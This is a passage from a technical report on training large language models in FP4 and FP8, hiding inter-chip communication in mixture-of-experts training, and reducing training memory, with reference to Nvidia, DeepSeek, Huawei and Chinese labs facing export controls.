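For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens in different number formats. The loss was about 1.5 per cent higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and 2.5 per cent higher with MXFP4 than with BF16. MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

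### Rotation and rounding

FP4 training needs more than block scales to stay stable. In Nvidia's tests, training diverged when all linear layers (those that multiply by weight matrices) ran in FP4. Nvidia's recipe therefore keeps about 15 per cent of these layers in higher precision, mostly at the end of the network, and adds three other measures.

One is a rotation called a random Hadamard transform, which spreads outliers across a group of numbers. It replaces 16 numbers with 16 different sums and differences of all of them, each divided by four. For example, a group with one outlier of 16 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen numbers that are each 4 or −4. The transform also flips signs at random, which makes a regular pattern of outliers less likely to survive. The kernel rotates both matrices before multiplying them, so the rotations cancel out in the product. Nvidia uses the rotation only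 when calculating weight gradients.

Gradients also get stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. A value of 2.3 has a 70 per cent chance of becoming 2 and a 30 per cent chance of becoming 3, so the average is still 2.3. Ordinary rounding would turn every 2.3 into 2, and over many steps such errors could push the weights in one direction.

Nvidia uses one scale for each 16-by-16 square of weights, so that a matrix rounds to the same values when the backward pass transposes it. Otherwise the backward pass would calculate gradients for slightly different weights than the forward pass used. When Nvidia removed any one of these measures partway through training a 12-billion-weight model, the loss got worse.

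### The largest FP4 training runs

| Model | Weights (used per token) | Tokens trained in NVFP4 | Loss above higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 12B test model, 2025 | 12 billion (all) | 10 trillion | under 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end (against FP8) |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 2026 | 120 billion (12 billion) | 25 trillion | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | under 0.4% (against short BF16 branches) |

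Nvidia trained all three. By the formula 6 × N × D, Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia calls this run the largest demonstration of stable NVFP4 training so far. To check how NVFP4 affected the loss, Nvidia copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Because the copies started from weights trained in FP4, the comparison may understate the gap between FP4 training and training in BF16 from the beginning.

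The claim that training was stable also needs qualification, because training diverged twice. Nvidia traced the first case, at around 8 trillion tokens, to summing some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to reduce communication. It never explained the second, at around 16 trillion. Switching everything to BF16 did not help, so FP4 rounding at that point was probably not the cause, though the earlier 16 trillion tokens of FP4 training could have contributed. Nvidia avoided the problem by going back to an earlier copy of the model, lowering the learning rate (which scales the weight updates) sooner and ending the run at 20 trillion tokens.

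*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that by the end of pretraining, the gradients of 7 per cent of the model's weights were exactly zero. In a comparison on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 because it rounded very small values to zero.

Short tests can miss such problems. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several recipes on runs of up to 1 trillion tokens. An 8-billion-weight model with every linear layer in FP4 trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking settled only well past 150 billion tokens. The best recipe kept the last 15 per cent of the layers in BF16. Its final loss was less than 1.2 per cent above that of BF16 training on the 8-billion-weight model, and less than 0.81 per cent above it on a 30-billion-weight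 mixture of experts.

### How much speed FP4 adds

The peak FP4 rate is four times the BF16 rate on Nvidia's GB200 and six times on the newer GB300. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a model with 4 billion weights, gives a speed gain of only about 20 per cent over BF16 for a whole training run in NVFP4. If conversions took no time and multiplication ran four times as fast, that gain would mean that only about 22 per cent of the original step time was spent on operations that were moved to FP4.

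A gain of 20 per cent is within the range that FP8 already gives large mixture-of-experts models. The higher loss may also cancel some of the gain. In Nvidia's comparison of the two formats, closing a gap of one percentage point in loss took 36 per cent more tokens. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.4 per cent would take 13 per cent more tokens, and closing a gap of 0.8 per cent would take 28 per cent more.

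That is a strict measure, because a slightly higher loss may not make the model noticeably worse. Nvidia's 12-billion-weight model scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 per cent for the version trained in FP8, although it was about three points worse at coding. When Nvidia switched a copy of Nemotron 3 Super to 8-bit training late in the run, the loss improved but the test scores did not.

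Transformer Engine includes the FP4 kernels, so restricted labs can download them, but the kernels only speed up training on Blackwell chips. On the evidence so far, the lack of FP4 arithmetic has probably been only a small disadvantage for those labs in training. That could change if developers find ways to run more of each training step in FP4.

### Storing in FP4 and multiplying in FP8

Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, has published code that uses FP4 on Hopper chips for storage and communication only. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, describe the method. In the forward pass, an expert layer works as follows:

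1. Before a chip sends tokens to their experts, a kernel converts the data from BF16 to MXFP4 and packs two numbers into each byte.
2. A modified version of DeepEP, DeepSeek's open communication library, sends the packed data.
3. The receiving chip converts the numbers to FP8 and multiplies them on its ordinary FP8 units.
4. The experts' results travel back in BF16.
5. The chip keeps a copy of the input in FP4 for the backward pass.

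In the backward pass, a single kernel converts the stored copy to FP8 and transposes it. The team sends gradients in the usual FP8 format because it found that converting them to FP4 and back took more time than sending smaller messages saved.

Zhang and colleagues convert FP4 to FP8 by rearranging the bits directly, avoiding the extra time and memory traffic of the more obvious route through BF16. For example, the number 3 is 1.5 × 2¹, which FP4 stores as sign 0, exponent 10, fraction 1. The two formats count exponents from different starting points, so the kernel adds 6 to the exponent and puts the fraction bit at the front of FP8's three fraction bits. The result is sign 0, exponent 1000, fraction 100, which is 3 in FP8.

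The scales also need converting, since each FP8 block of 128 numbers holds four MXFP4 blocks of 32. The kernel bases the new scale on the largest of the four old ones and lowers the exponents in the other blocks to compensate. As in FP8-Flow-MoE, this works because the scales are powers of two, though numbers in a block with a very small scale can become zero.

The saving in traffic follows from the sizes of the numbers and their scales. The FP8 version has a 4-byte scale for every 128 numbers, and the FP4 version has a 1-byte scale for every 32:

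FP8: 1 + 4/128 ≈ 1.03 bytes per value

FP4: 1/2 + 1/32 ≈ 0.53 bytes per value

This cuts the outward message by 48 per cent, but only in the forward pass. If the return trip takes 2 bytes per value and the backward pass repeats both trips in the usual formats, total traffic falls by about 8 per cent, from 6.06 to 5.56 bytes per value.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a 671-billion-weight model built like V3, using 256 Hopper GPUs. The table shows tokens per second per GPU, with peak memory use in brackets as a share of the GPU's 80 gigabytes.

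| Recomputed in the backward pass | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 storage, FP8 arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, normalisation and experts | 1,122 (68%) | 1,157 (74%) | 1,156 (59%) |
| Attention, normalisation and ordinary feed-forward layers | out of memory | out of memory | 1,248 (61%) |
| One attention projection only | out of memory | out of memory | 1,302 (70%) |

With the same recomputation, FP4 storage made training no faster than FP8, but it reduced peak memory from 74.2 to 59.4 per cent of the GPU's capacity. That is a drop of 14.8 percentage points (the paper writes "per cent"), or 11.8 gigabytes, which is a fifth of the memory the FP8 version used. The team used the freed memory to store more intermediate results instead of recalculating them, which raised the speed to 1,302 tokens per second. This was 12.5 per cent faster than the best FP8 setting that fitted in memory, equivalent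 to adding 32 GPUs to a cluster of 256.

The gain disappears when memory is not the constraint. On a model with 236 billion weights, the fastest FP4 setting reached 1,723 tokens per second, compared with 1,831 for FP8 and 1,839 for BF16. The conversions still took time, and there was less recomputation to avoid. Larger clusters also need the method less, because each GPU holds a smaller part of the model. Nvidia's library trained V3 at 1,412 tokens per second per GPU in FP8 on 1,024 H100s, faster than Zhejiang Lab's best result. FP4 storage therefore suits a lab that wants to train a very large model on relatively few Hopper chips.

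The evidence on accuracy is thin. The team measured speed and memory at 671 billion weights, but tested the loss only on a 16-billion-weight model trained on 160 billion tokens. The loss ended 0.61 per cent above BF16, against 0.29 per cent for ordinary FP8. The method should be less fragile than full FP4 training because it multiplies in FP8, but the test was too short to expose the late divergence that Agrusa and colleagues saw.

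### DeepSeek-V4's expert weights

DeepSeek introduced FP4 after pretraining V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights that uses 49 billion of them per token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the lab pretrained the model on 33 trillion tokens and then used quantisation-aware training, in which a model learns to work with rounded weights. The lab applied this training mainly to the experts, which take up much of the memory.

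At each training step, the software rounds a copy of the FP32 expert weights to MXFP4, converts that copy to FP8 and uses it in the forward and backward passes. It then applies the gradients to the FP32 weights as if no rounding had happened. The weights gradually settle at values that still work well after rounding.

Rounding to FP4 loses information, but converting from FP4 to FP8 does not. FP8 has three fraction bits and FP4 has one, so FP8 can represent FP4's fractions exactly. DeepSeek's FP8 format has one scale for each block of 128 by 128 weights, which contains 512 MXFP4 blocks with their own scales. FP8's two extra exponent bits have to cover the differences between these scales. FP4's largest value, 6, can be multiplied by 64 to give 384, which is below FP8's limit of 448. Its smallest nonzero value, 0.5, can be divided by 256 to give 1/512, the smallest FP8 can represent. The conversion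 is therefore exact as long as the largest scale in a 128 by 128 block is no more than 64 × 256 = 16,384 times the smallest. DeepSeek checked that its weights meet this condition, and it could reuse its FP8 training system unchanged.

None of this reduces the resources needed for the training step, because the FP32 weights and the FP8 multiplications remain. The savings come when the model generates text, for users or during reinforcement learning (in which the model learns from its own answers), because the chips then read the expert weights from memory in FP4. If nearly all of V4-Pro's weights are in its experts, the weights shrink from about 1.6 terabytes to 0.85 and fit in the memory of 11 chips with 80 gigabytes each, instead of 20. DeepSeek notes that existing hardware multiplies FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8.

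### Low-bit training on Ascend chips

BitCPM-CANN uses fewer than four bits per weight on Huawei's Ascend 910B. It comes from OpenBMB, an open-source project linked to the Chinese company ModelBest. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 (about 1.58 bits of information), multiplied by a scale shared by a group of weights. According to the model card for *BitCPM-CANN-3B*, models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights kept 95.7 to 97.2 per cent of the average test score of their full-precision versions, while the smallest, with 0.5 billion, kept 90.1 per cent.

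As with V4, the software simulates the rounding during training. This slowed training by about 5 per cent, from 155 trillion to 148 trillion operations per second per chip. The finished models need about a sixth of the memory when they generate text. BitCPM-CANN shows that developers can build and run quantisation-aware training on Ascend chips, but it does not increase the amount of training a lab can do on them.

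Huawei researchers have tried full FP4 pretraining. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared MXFP4 and NVFP4 with HiFloat4, a Huawei format that has three levels of scales for each block of 64 numbers. Without rotation or stochastic rounding, HiFloat4 ended with a loss 1.55 per cent above that of full-precision training. MXFP4 ended 1.79 per cent above it even with several stabilising methods. NVFP4 ended 2.00 per cent above it with a tensor-wide scale and diverged without one. Adding a rotation brought HiFloat4 within 1 per cent. The recipe uses FP4 for all linear layers except the embedding and output layers. A similar arrangement failed after 300 billion tokens in tests by Agrusa and colleagues, so this recipe needs a much longer trial.

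The Huawei team multiplied in BF16 and only simulated FP4, because no Ascend chip yet supported MXFP4 or HiFloat4 directly. The experiment therefore did not measure how fast FP4 training would run. Huawei has specified an MXFP4 rate of 2,000 trillion operations per second for its Ascend 950 chips, twice the FP8 rate. Those chips would let Chinese labs do FP4 arithmetic on domestic hardware, although Nvidia's published kernels would not run on them.

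## Hiding the time chips spend exchanging data

Low-precision formats speed up multiplication, but a chip still has to wait if the next data it needs is on another chip. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, much of this data moves in two steps. During dispatch, each chip sends tokens to experts on other chips. During combine, it receives the experts' results for those tokens and adds them up. The results have to return because the next layer's attention step needs each finished token alongside the others in its text. Each MoE layer therefore requires two exchanges in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass.

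V3 has 58 MoE layers, and DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Each token goes to eight of those experts, and a shared expert also processes every token. A token is represented by 7,168 numbers, so each copy takes up about 7 kilobytes when sent to an expert in FP8 and about 14 when the result is returned in BF16.

The H800 made these exchanges slow. Its links to other GPUs in the same server carry 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 450 on the H100. Zhao and colleagues put the H800's achievable speed at about 160. A network port between servers carries 50 gigabytes per second in theory and about 40 in practice. DeepSeek estimated that communication between servers would take about as long as the computation, so without overlapping the two, the chips would have spent roughly half their time waiting.

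### Limiting each token to four servers

DeepSeek first reduced the traffic on the slowest links, which connect the servers. If several of a token's experts are on the same server, the token is sent there only once. One GPU receives it and forwards copies to the GPUs that hold those experts, over the faster links inside the server. The time spent on the network then depends on how many servers a token is sent to, not on how many experts it uses.

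V3's routing rule limits that number to four. For each token, the software adds up the two highest expert scores on each server and picks the four servers with the highest totals. It then chooses the eight highest-scoring experts on those servers. This is called node-limited routing (a node is a server).

Without forwarding or a limit, each token would need eight network transfers, one for each expert. If experts were chosen at random, they would be on about 5.3 of the eight servers on average, so forwarding alone would eliminate about a third of the transfers. The limit of four cuts the remaining transfers by about a quarter, but it also restricts which experts the model can combine. DeepSeek removed the limit in V4 and redesigned how it divides work among chips to keep training efficient.

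### DualPipe's two-way schedule

DualPipe gives chips other work to do while tokens move between them. It is a form of pipeline parallelism, in which different groups of GPUs hold different layers. DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages and split each batch into smaller micro-batches that pass through the stages one after another. An ordinary pipeline has idle time, called the bubble, because the last stage must wait for the first micro-batch to reach it and the first stage must wait for the last gradients to return.

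DualPipe feeds micro-batches in from both ends. Each group of GPUs holds two stages, for example the first and the last, and so has two streams of work. For most of the step, it can pair a forward pass from one stream with a backward pass from the other. The two do not depend on each other, so the GPUs can compute one while data for the other is in transit:

1. While the forward micro-batch's tokens travel to their experts, the GPUs compute part of the backward micro-batch.
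2. When the tokens arrive, the GPUs run the experts on them, and the backward micro-batch's data travels.
3. While the experts' results return, the GPUs go back to the backward micro-batch.

The schedule also splits the backward pass in two. The GPUs calculate the error signal first because the backward pass through earlier layers depends on it. Nothing uses the weight gradients until the end of the step, so the GPUs can calculate them whenever they would otherwise be idle.

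DeepSeek gives formulas for the bubble. Let P be the number of stages, F and B the time a micro-batch takes to go forward and backward through one stage, W the part of B spent on weight gradients, and FB the time for an overlapped pair:

ordinary schedule: (P − 1) × (F + B)

DualPipe: (P/2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W)

Suppose the forward computation and each half of the backward computation take one unit of time, and communication adds one unit to each pass. Then F is 2, B is 3 and W is 1. FB is 3, because the two units of communication run during the three units of computation. With 16 stages, the bubble is 75 units in the ordinary schedule and 21 in DualPipe.

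When Zhao and colleagues measured V3's training on 2,048 H800s, a step took 19.9 seconds, of which 14.0 were spent on overlapped pairs and 2.1, or about 10 per cent, were bubble. Counting attention, the chips achieved 39 per cent of their BF16 peak. DualPipe's main drawback is that each GPU has to hold the weights of two stages, but DeepSeek considers this minor because the experts, which make up most of the weights, are spread over 64 GPUs.

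Nvidia's library uses a similar overlap. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* explains that the library can also run the shared expert while tokens travel to and from the other experts.

### DeepEP's transfer kernels

Overlap works only if the transfers do not take too much of the chip away from computation. On an H800, the chip's processors have to prepare network messages, forward tokens within the server and add up returning results. During V3's training, DeepSeek reserved up to 20 of the 132 processors on each GPU (15 per cent) for this work, leaving those processors' tensor cores idle.

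DeepSeek (2025) released DualPipe and its transfer kernels, DeepEP, in the last week of February 2025. It described DeepEP as the first open library for expert-parallel communication, and later released a second version. The table shows DeepSeek's published speeds for both versions, in gigabytes per second for each GPU.

| DeepEP version and chips | GPUs | Dispatch | Combine | Processors used per GPU |
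|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, H800, one server | 8 | 153 | 158 | – |
| First, H800, two servers | 16 | 43 | 43 | – |
| Second, Hopper, two servers | 16 | 90 | 81 | 12 |
| Second, Hopper, four servers | 32 | 61 | 61 | 6 |
| Second, Blackwell, one server | 8 | 726 | 740 | 64 |
| Second, Blackwell, one server, fewest processors | 8 | 643 | 675 | 24 |

The first version used nearly all of the 160 gigabytes per second available inside an H800 server. The second version's bandwidth figures for Hopper exceed the network port's 50 gigabytes per second because they include data that never leaves the server. If tokens are spread evenly, half of the traffic stays within a server when there are two servers, and a quarter when there are four. The network then carries about 45 gigabytes per second in both cases, or 90 per cent of the port's capacity.

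Little bandwidth is left to gain, so the more useful improvement is in the number of processors needed to exchange data. According to *DeepEP*, the second version needs only 4 to 6 for training like V3's, compared with 24 for the first. That leaves at least 126 processors for computation instead of 108, or about 17 per cent more. Training speeds up by less than that, because computation does not always limit how fast a step runs.

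PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* describes an outside test of DeepEP, run with the cloud company Nebius. DeepEP alone raised the training speed of a V3 model by 32 per cent on 256 Nvidia B200s. Adding 8-bit arithmetic brought the gain to 41 per cent and the speed to 918 tokens per second, evidently for each GPU. The speed before either change was therefore only about 650, far below the 1,540 that DeepSeek got from each H800, a much slower chip. DeepEP can greatly speed up training on a system that communicates poorly, but a lab whose system already hides most of its communication should expect a smaller gain.

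Other companies have improved the library too. DeepSeek hosts an experimental version by Tencent that avoids copying data before sending it, and one by Ant Group that frees processors from handling network transfers.

### Processing experts in waves

DualPipe hides communication behind computation on a different micro-batch. V4's method hides it within a single MoE layer, which also helps when a model generates text and has no backward pass to overlap with communication. An expert mainly performs two multiplications. The first turns the token into a list of a different length, the expert's internal width (2,048 numbers in V3, down from 7,168), and the second restores the original length. An MoE layer therefore has four stages: dispatch, first multiplication, second multiplication and combine.

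*Comet* (2025), a system from ByteDance, overlaps these stages in two pairs. It starts the first multiplication on tokens that have arrived while others are still in transit, and sends back finished results while the second multiplication continues. It also adjusts how it divides the chip between transfers and computation. But dispatch overlaps only with the first multiplication and combine only with the second, so one pair may have too much communication while the other has too little.

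DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups called waves. As soon as every expert in a wave has its tokens, the chip starts computing that wave. Meanwhile, tokens for the next wave arrive and results from the previous one go back. Communication can then overlap with computation except at the start of the first wave and the end of the last.

For example, suppose the first multiplication takes 2 units of time and the second takes 1, while dispatch takes 1 and combine takes 2. The first multiplication takes twice as much arithmetic as the second because it uses two weight matrices, and combine sends twice as many bytes as dispatch.

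| Method | Time for the layer |
|---|---|
| No overlap | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
| Two pairs, as in Comet | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Many small waves | slightly over 3 |

To make such small steps worthwhile, DeepSeek put all four stages into one kernel, called MegaMoE. Separate kernels would have to start and stop for every wave. Each GPU also reads the tokens it needs directly from other GPUs' memory, because having the senders notify it of every small delivery would take too long.

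*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, compared with strong versions that used separate kernels, the wave method made general inference (generating text with a finished model) 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast. It made work where delays matter most, such as serving AI agents at high speed or generating answers for reinforcement learning, up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek validated the method on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend NPUs but does not give separate figures for the two.

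These gains do not carry over to pretraining, where V4 still uses DualPipe, which already hides much of the communication. They matter more for reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating answers.

DeepSeek published the Nvidia version of MegaMoE in April 2026 as part of its matrix library. *DeepGEMM* describes a kernel that multiplies 8-bit inputs by 4-bit weights while data moves over the fast links between chips. Hopper's tensor cores cannot multiply those two formats directly, so a lab with H800s or H200s would have to adapt the code. AMD's *Mega MoE* documents a version for training on AMD chips.

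### How fast the links need to be

DeepSeek gives a simple condition for hiding communication completely. Let C be a chip's arithmetic rate and B its link speed in one direction. For each token that goes to an expert, let V(comp) be the number of operations and V(comm) the number of bytes sent. Computation takes V(comp)/C seconds and communication takes V(comm)/B, so communication fits behind computation if

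V(comm)/B ≤ V(comp)/C, or C/B ≤ V(comp)/V(comm)

If a token is a list of h numbers and the expert's internal width is d, the expert has three weight matrices with h × d weights each. At two operations per weight, that makes 6hd operations. The token travels out as h bytes in FP8 and the result comes back as 2h bytes in BF16, which makes 3h. Therefore

C/B ≤ 6hd/3h = 2d

The length of the token cancels out. V4-Pro's experts have an internal width of 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. Each gigabyte per second of link speed is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second.

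The next table applies this limit to four chips. It uses 8-bit arithmetic for Nvidia's chips and 16-bit for the Ascend 910C, which has no FP8 units. The "achieved" column assumes every chip reaches 78 per cent of its peak while multiplying, as DeepGEMM's fastest kernel does on the H800. This report has no such measurement for the H20 or the 910C. The rows for links between servers assume each chip has a network port of 50 gigabytes per second.

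| Chip and link | One-way speed (GB/s) | C/B at peak | C/B achieved | Below 6,144? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, within a server | 450 | 4,400 | 3,440 | yes |
| H800, within a server | 200 | 9,900 | 7,750 | no |
| H20, within a server | 450 | 660 | 520 | yes |
| Ascend 910C, fast links | 392 | 1,920 | 1,500 | yes |
| H100 or H800, between servers | 50 | 39,600 | 31,000 | no |
| H20, between servers | 50 | 5,920 | 4,640 | yes |
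| Ascend 910C, ordinary network | 50 | 15,000 | 11,800 | no |

The H20 is the only chip that passes both within and between servers. It passes because its arithmetic is slow, but its margin on the network is thin. At a more realistic network speed of 40 gigabytes per second, it passes at its achieved arithmetic rate (5,800) but not at its peak rate (7,400). The H200 has the same arithmetic speed and links as the H100, so it also passes within a server and fails between servers.

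The last row understates the Ascend 910C's performance because Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system extends the fast links to 384 chips in many servers, so experts can be spread much more widely before tokens have to use the ordinary network. The result also depends on sending tokens in 8 bits. Sending them in 16 bits both ways lowers the limit to 4,608, which the fast links still meet easily.

Within a server, the H800 can hide the time it spends exchanging data only if its arithmetic runs below about 1,230 trillion operations per second, or 980 trillion at the link speed it achieves in practice. DeepGEMM's kernels for large matrices can exceed both limits, but many smaller multiplications are slower, so their communication can still be hidden.

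Failing the test does not make overlap useless. If communication takes q times as long as computation, perfect overlap makes a layer faster by a factor of

(1 + q) ÷ (the larger of 1 and q)

The gain is at most 2, and it reaches 2 only when the two times are equal. For an H100 within a server, q is 3,440 ÷ 6,144 = 0.56 and the gain is 1.56, which is within DeepSeek's measured range. For an H800 with an achieved link speed of 160 gigabytes per second, q is about 1.6. Overlap would make the layer about 1.6 times as fast, but the chip would still spend over a third of the time waiting.

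### How V3 hid its network traffic

V3's training run kept 2,048 H800s busy over a network of this kind, even though the rows for links between servers seem to rule it out. The condition is stricter than the one V3 had to meet, for two reasons. It counts one transfer for each expert, but V3 sends a token once to each server and uses at least two experts there on average. It also counts only the experts' arithmetic, but DualPipe can hide communication behind attention and everything else the other micro-batch needs.

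V3's actual traffic can be estimated from the data sent for each token. In each layer, a token visits up to four servers, and each round trip transfers about 21.5 kilobytes, or 86 kilobytes for four servers. The backward pass sends about the same amount again, bringing the total over 58 layers to about 10 megabytes per token. Each GPU processed 1,540 tokens per second, so it had to send about 15 gigabytes per second, less than 40 per cent of what its network port could carry in practice.

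This average is lower than DeepSeek's one-to-one estimate would suggest, perhaps because real transfers come in bursts and must wait for the busiest chip. It explains how DeepSeek could hide nearly all of the communication, and shows that V3 benefited from having a lot of other work to hide it behind. If DeepSeek had made the rest of the step three times as fast, the network would have become the bottleneck.

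### The limits of overlap

Overlapping communication with computation reduces waiting, but a training step still takes at least as long as its computation. The H20 is slow at training even when nearly all of its communication is hidden, because it computes slowly. Removing the waiting helps the H800 far more, since its computing speed was not reduced.

Running the arithmetic units, memory and network together also uses more power. DeepSeek found that fused kernels load all three heavily at once, so the chip may slow down to stay within its power limit. The company asks chipmakers to leave more power headroom for such work.

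Faster arithmetic makes communication harder to hide. In BF16, the H800 has a C/B of about 4,950 within a server at its nominal link speed, which is below V4-Pro's limit. FP8 doubles the arithmetic rate and pushes the H800 over the limit. Nvidia's B200, which has links of 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, has a C/B of about 5,000 in FP8. If both inputs were in FP4, its C/B would rise to about 10,000 and it would also exceed the limit. A lab that speeds up its arithmetic therefore needs faster links, smaller messages or experts with a larger internal width.

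Model design can also raise or lower the limit. V3's experts have an internal width of 2,048, so its limit is 4,096, a third lower than V4-Pro's. A model with fewer, wider experts is easier to train efficiently on chips with slow links, but many small experts may make a better model for the same amount of arithmetic.

### Sending less data

When overlap is not enough, a lab can shrink the messages, as Zhejiang Lab did with the FP4 transfers on Hopper chips covered above. *FlashCommunication V2* (2025) goes as low as 2 bits per number by storing the largest and smallest values in each group separately, which narrows the range the other numbers must cover. The paper reports exchanges between experts up to twice as fast.

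Compression can take more time than it saves. Zhao and colleagues tested an 8-bit format that stores logarithms and found it more accurate than FP8. A 10-bit version was about as good as BF16 for returning experts' results. But converting numbers to logarithms and back could add 50 to 100 per cent to communication time, so DeepSeek did not use the format.

DeepSeek also compresses gradients when training V4. GPUs that hold copies of the same experts have to add their gradients together, and DeepSeek halves the traffic by sending the gradients in BF16 with stochastic rounding. The receiving GPUs add them in FP32, which avoids the BF16 sums that disrupted Nemotron 3 Ultra's training.

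Nvidia's *LatentMoE* (2026) changes the model itself. A small matrix shortens each token's list of numbers before dispatch, the experts process the shorter list, and another matrix restores the original length after combine. If the list is a quarter as long, each transfer is a quarter of the size. The routing network still uses the full-length list, so the shortening does not make the choice of experts worse.

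Nvidia uses most of this saving to send each token to more experts. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) compares a standard model, which sends lists of 4,096 numbers to 6 experts, with a LatentMoE version, which sends lists of 1,024 to 22. The total falls only 8 per cent, from 24,576 numbers per token to 22,528, so the LatentMoE version is more accurate for about the same traffic. Its shorter lists reduce operations and bytes by the same factor, so the limit for hiding communication behind the experts' arithmetic is still 2d.

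A lab has to build LatentMoE into a model before pretraining. *Communicate the Change* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) presents EchoMoE, which can be added to a finished model with a small amount of further training. EchoMoE relies on a token's representation changing only gradually from layer to layer. In V3, a simple prediction from one MoE layer's input explains 88 per cent of the variation in the next layer's input.

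In EchoMoE's main test, every fourth layer sends the full token to all servers, which keep a copy. The three layers in between send only a compressed version of the difference from that copy, and all four compress the experts' results. The model, Qwen3-30B, uses lists of 2,048 numbers. EchoMoE shortens the differences to 512 numbers and the results to 768. If every token goes to every server, the average for each layer and server falls from 4,096 numbers to

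2,048/4 + (3/4 × 512) + 768 = 1,664

This is a 59 per cent reduction, close to the 58 per cent that Liu and colleagues report. On 32 GPUs in four servers, the model generated text 22.6 per cent faster. With a slow Ethernet network, the gain was as much as 2.38 times.

EchoMoE also lowered the model's average score on 18 tests by 3.8 percentage points. Four other models lost between 2.4 and 5.9 points when EchoMoE roughly halved their traffic. These are large losses for a lab competing on quality, and much larger than the losses from FP8. Liu and colleagues measured the gains only in inference, so it is unclear whether pretraining would work with such heavily compressed messages. For now, EchoMoE looks most useful to a lab that has to serve a model over slow links and can accept slightly worse answers.

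## Fitting training into less memory, and the control on memory chips

Faster arithmetic and better-hidden communication do not help a lab whose model does not fit in its chips' memory. Chinese chipmakers are also short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because the US has required a licence to send it to China since December 2024 and Chinese factories do not yet make enough. Memory-saving software could let labs train larger models on the chips they have, and it might let Huawei build more chips from the same amount of HBM.

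### What fills memory during training

The common training recipe uses 16 bytes of memory per weight. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) gives the same figure as the minimum for training in BF16 with AdamW, the most widely used optimiser. The table breaks down the 16 bytes for V3's 671 billion weights and compares the recipe with the formats DeepSeek used.

| What the chips store | Usual recipe (bytes per weight) | Total (terabytes) | V3's formats (bytes per weight) | Total (terabytes) |
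|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for multiplication | 2 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Gradients | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 2.7 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Optimiser's two averages | 8 | 5.4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Total | 16 | 10.7 | 13 | 8.7 |

The V3 column slightly understates the total, because DeepSeek kept a few layers in BF16.

The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that chips store during the forward pass for use in the backward pass. Their memory use grows with the number of tokens being processed, not the number of weights. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, activations in large mixture-of-experts models often use more memory than everything in the table combined.

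For each token that reaches an expert in V3, a straightforward program keeps 20,480 numbers: the input (7,168), the results of the first multiplication (4,096), the combination of those results that goes into the second multiplication (2,048) and the output (7,168). With eight experts per token, 58 expert layers and two bytes per number, each token needs about 19 megabytes. A single text of 4,096 tokens needs 78 gigabytes, nearly the whole memory of an H800, before counting attention.

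Splitting the layers into pipeline stages does not solve the problem. The first GPUs in the pipeline hold fewer layers, but they must keep activations for many micro-batches while they wait for gradients to return. Uneven routing adds to the load, because a popular expert can suddenly receive far more tokens than average.

### Splitting the training state across chips

In ordinary data parallelism, every chip processes different text but holds the same 16 bytes per weight. ZeRO, a method from Microsoft, removes the duplicates by giving each chip responsibility for one share of the model. PyTorch's FSDP (fully sharded data parallel) does the same. With N chips, the memory needed on each one is:

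- 4 + 12/N bytes per weight if the chips split the optimiser's averages and the precise copy
- 2 + 14/N if they also split the gradients
- 16/N if they also split the weights

For a model with 8 billion weights on 64 chips, memory per chip falls from 128 gigabytes to 33.5, 17.8 and 2.0 gigabytes respectively.

Splitting the optimiser state adds almost no communication. Chips normally add up their gradients and distribute the sums, which moves about four bytes per weight. With a split optimiser, each chip receives only its share of the summed gradients (two bytes), updates its share of the weights and sends the new weights to the others (two bytes). Splitting the weights as well raises the total to six bytes, because every chip must collect each layer's weights for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. If the chips process a batch in several pieces, they may have to collect the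 weights again for each piece. The extra communication is a problem for a lab with slow links, and DeepSeek split only the optimiser state when it trained V3.

The method does not depend on Nvidia's chips. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* describes its use on Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel GPUs, where it allowed small mixture-of-experts models to fit in memory without any other form of splitting. With expert parallelism, there are fewer copies of each expert than of the attention layers, so fewer chips can share an expert's optimiser state. The Aurora team wrote a version that accounts for this and found that it performed better.

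Splitting works best for labs with many chips. An even split of 10.7 terabytes over the 2,048 GPUs that trained V3 puts only 5.2 gigabytes on each. An even split over 256 GPUs puts 42 gigabytes on each, which leaves less than half of an H800's memory for activations.

### Storing fewer activations

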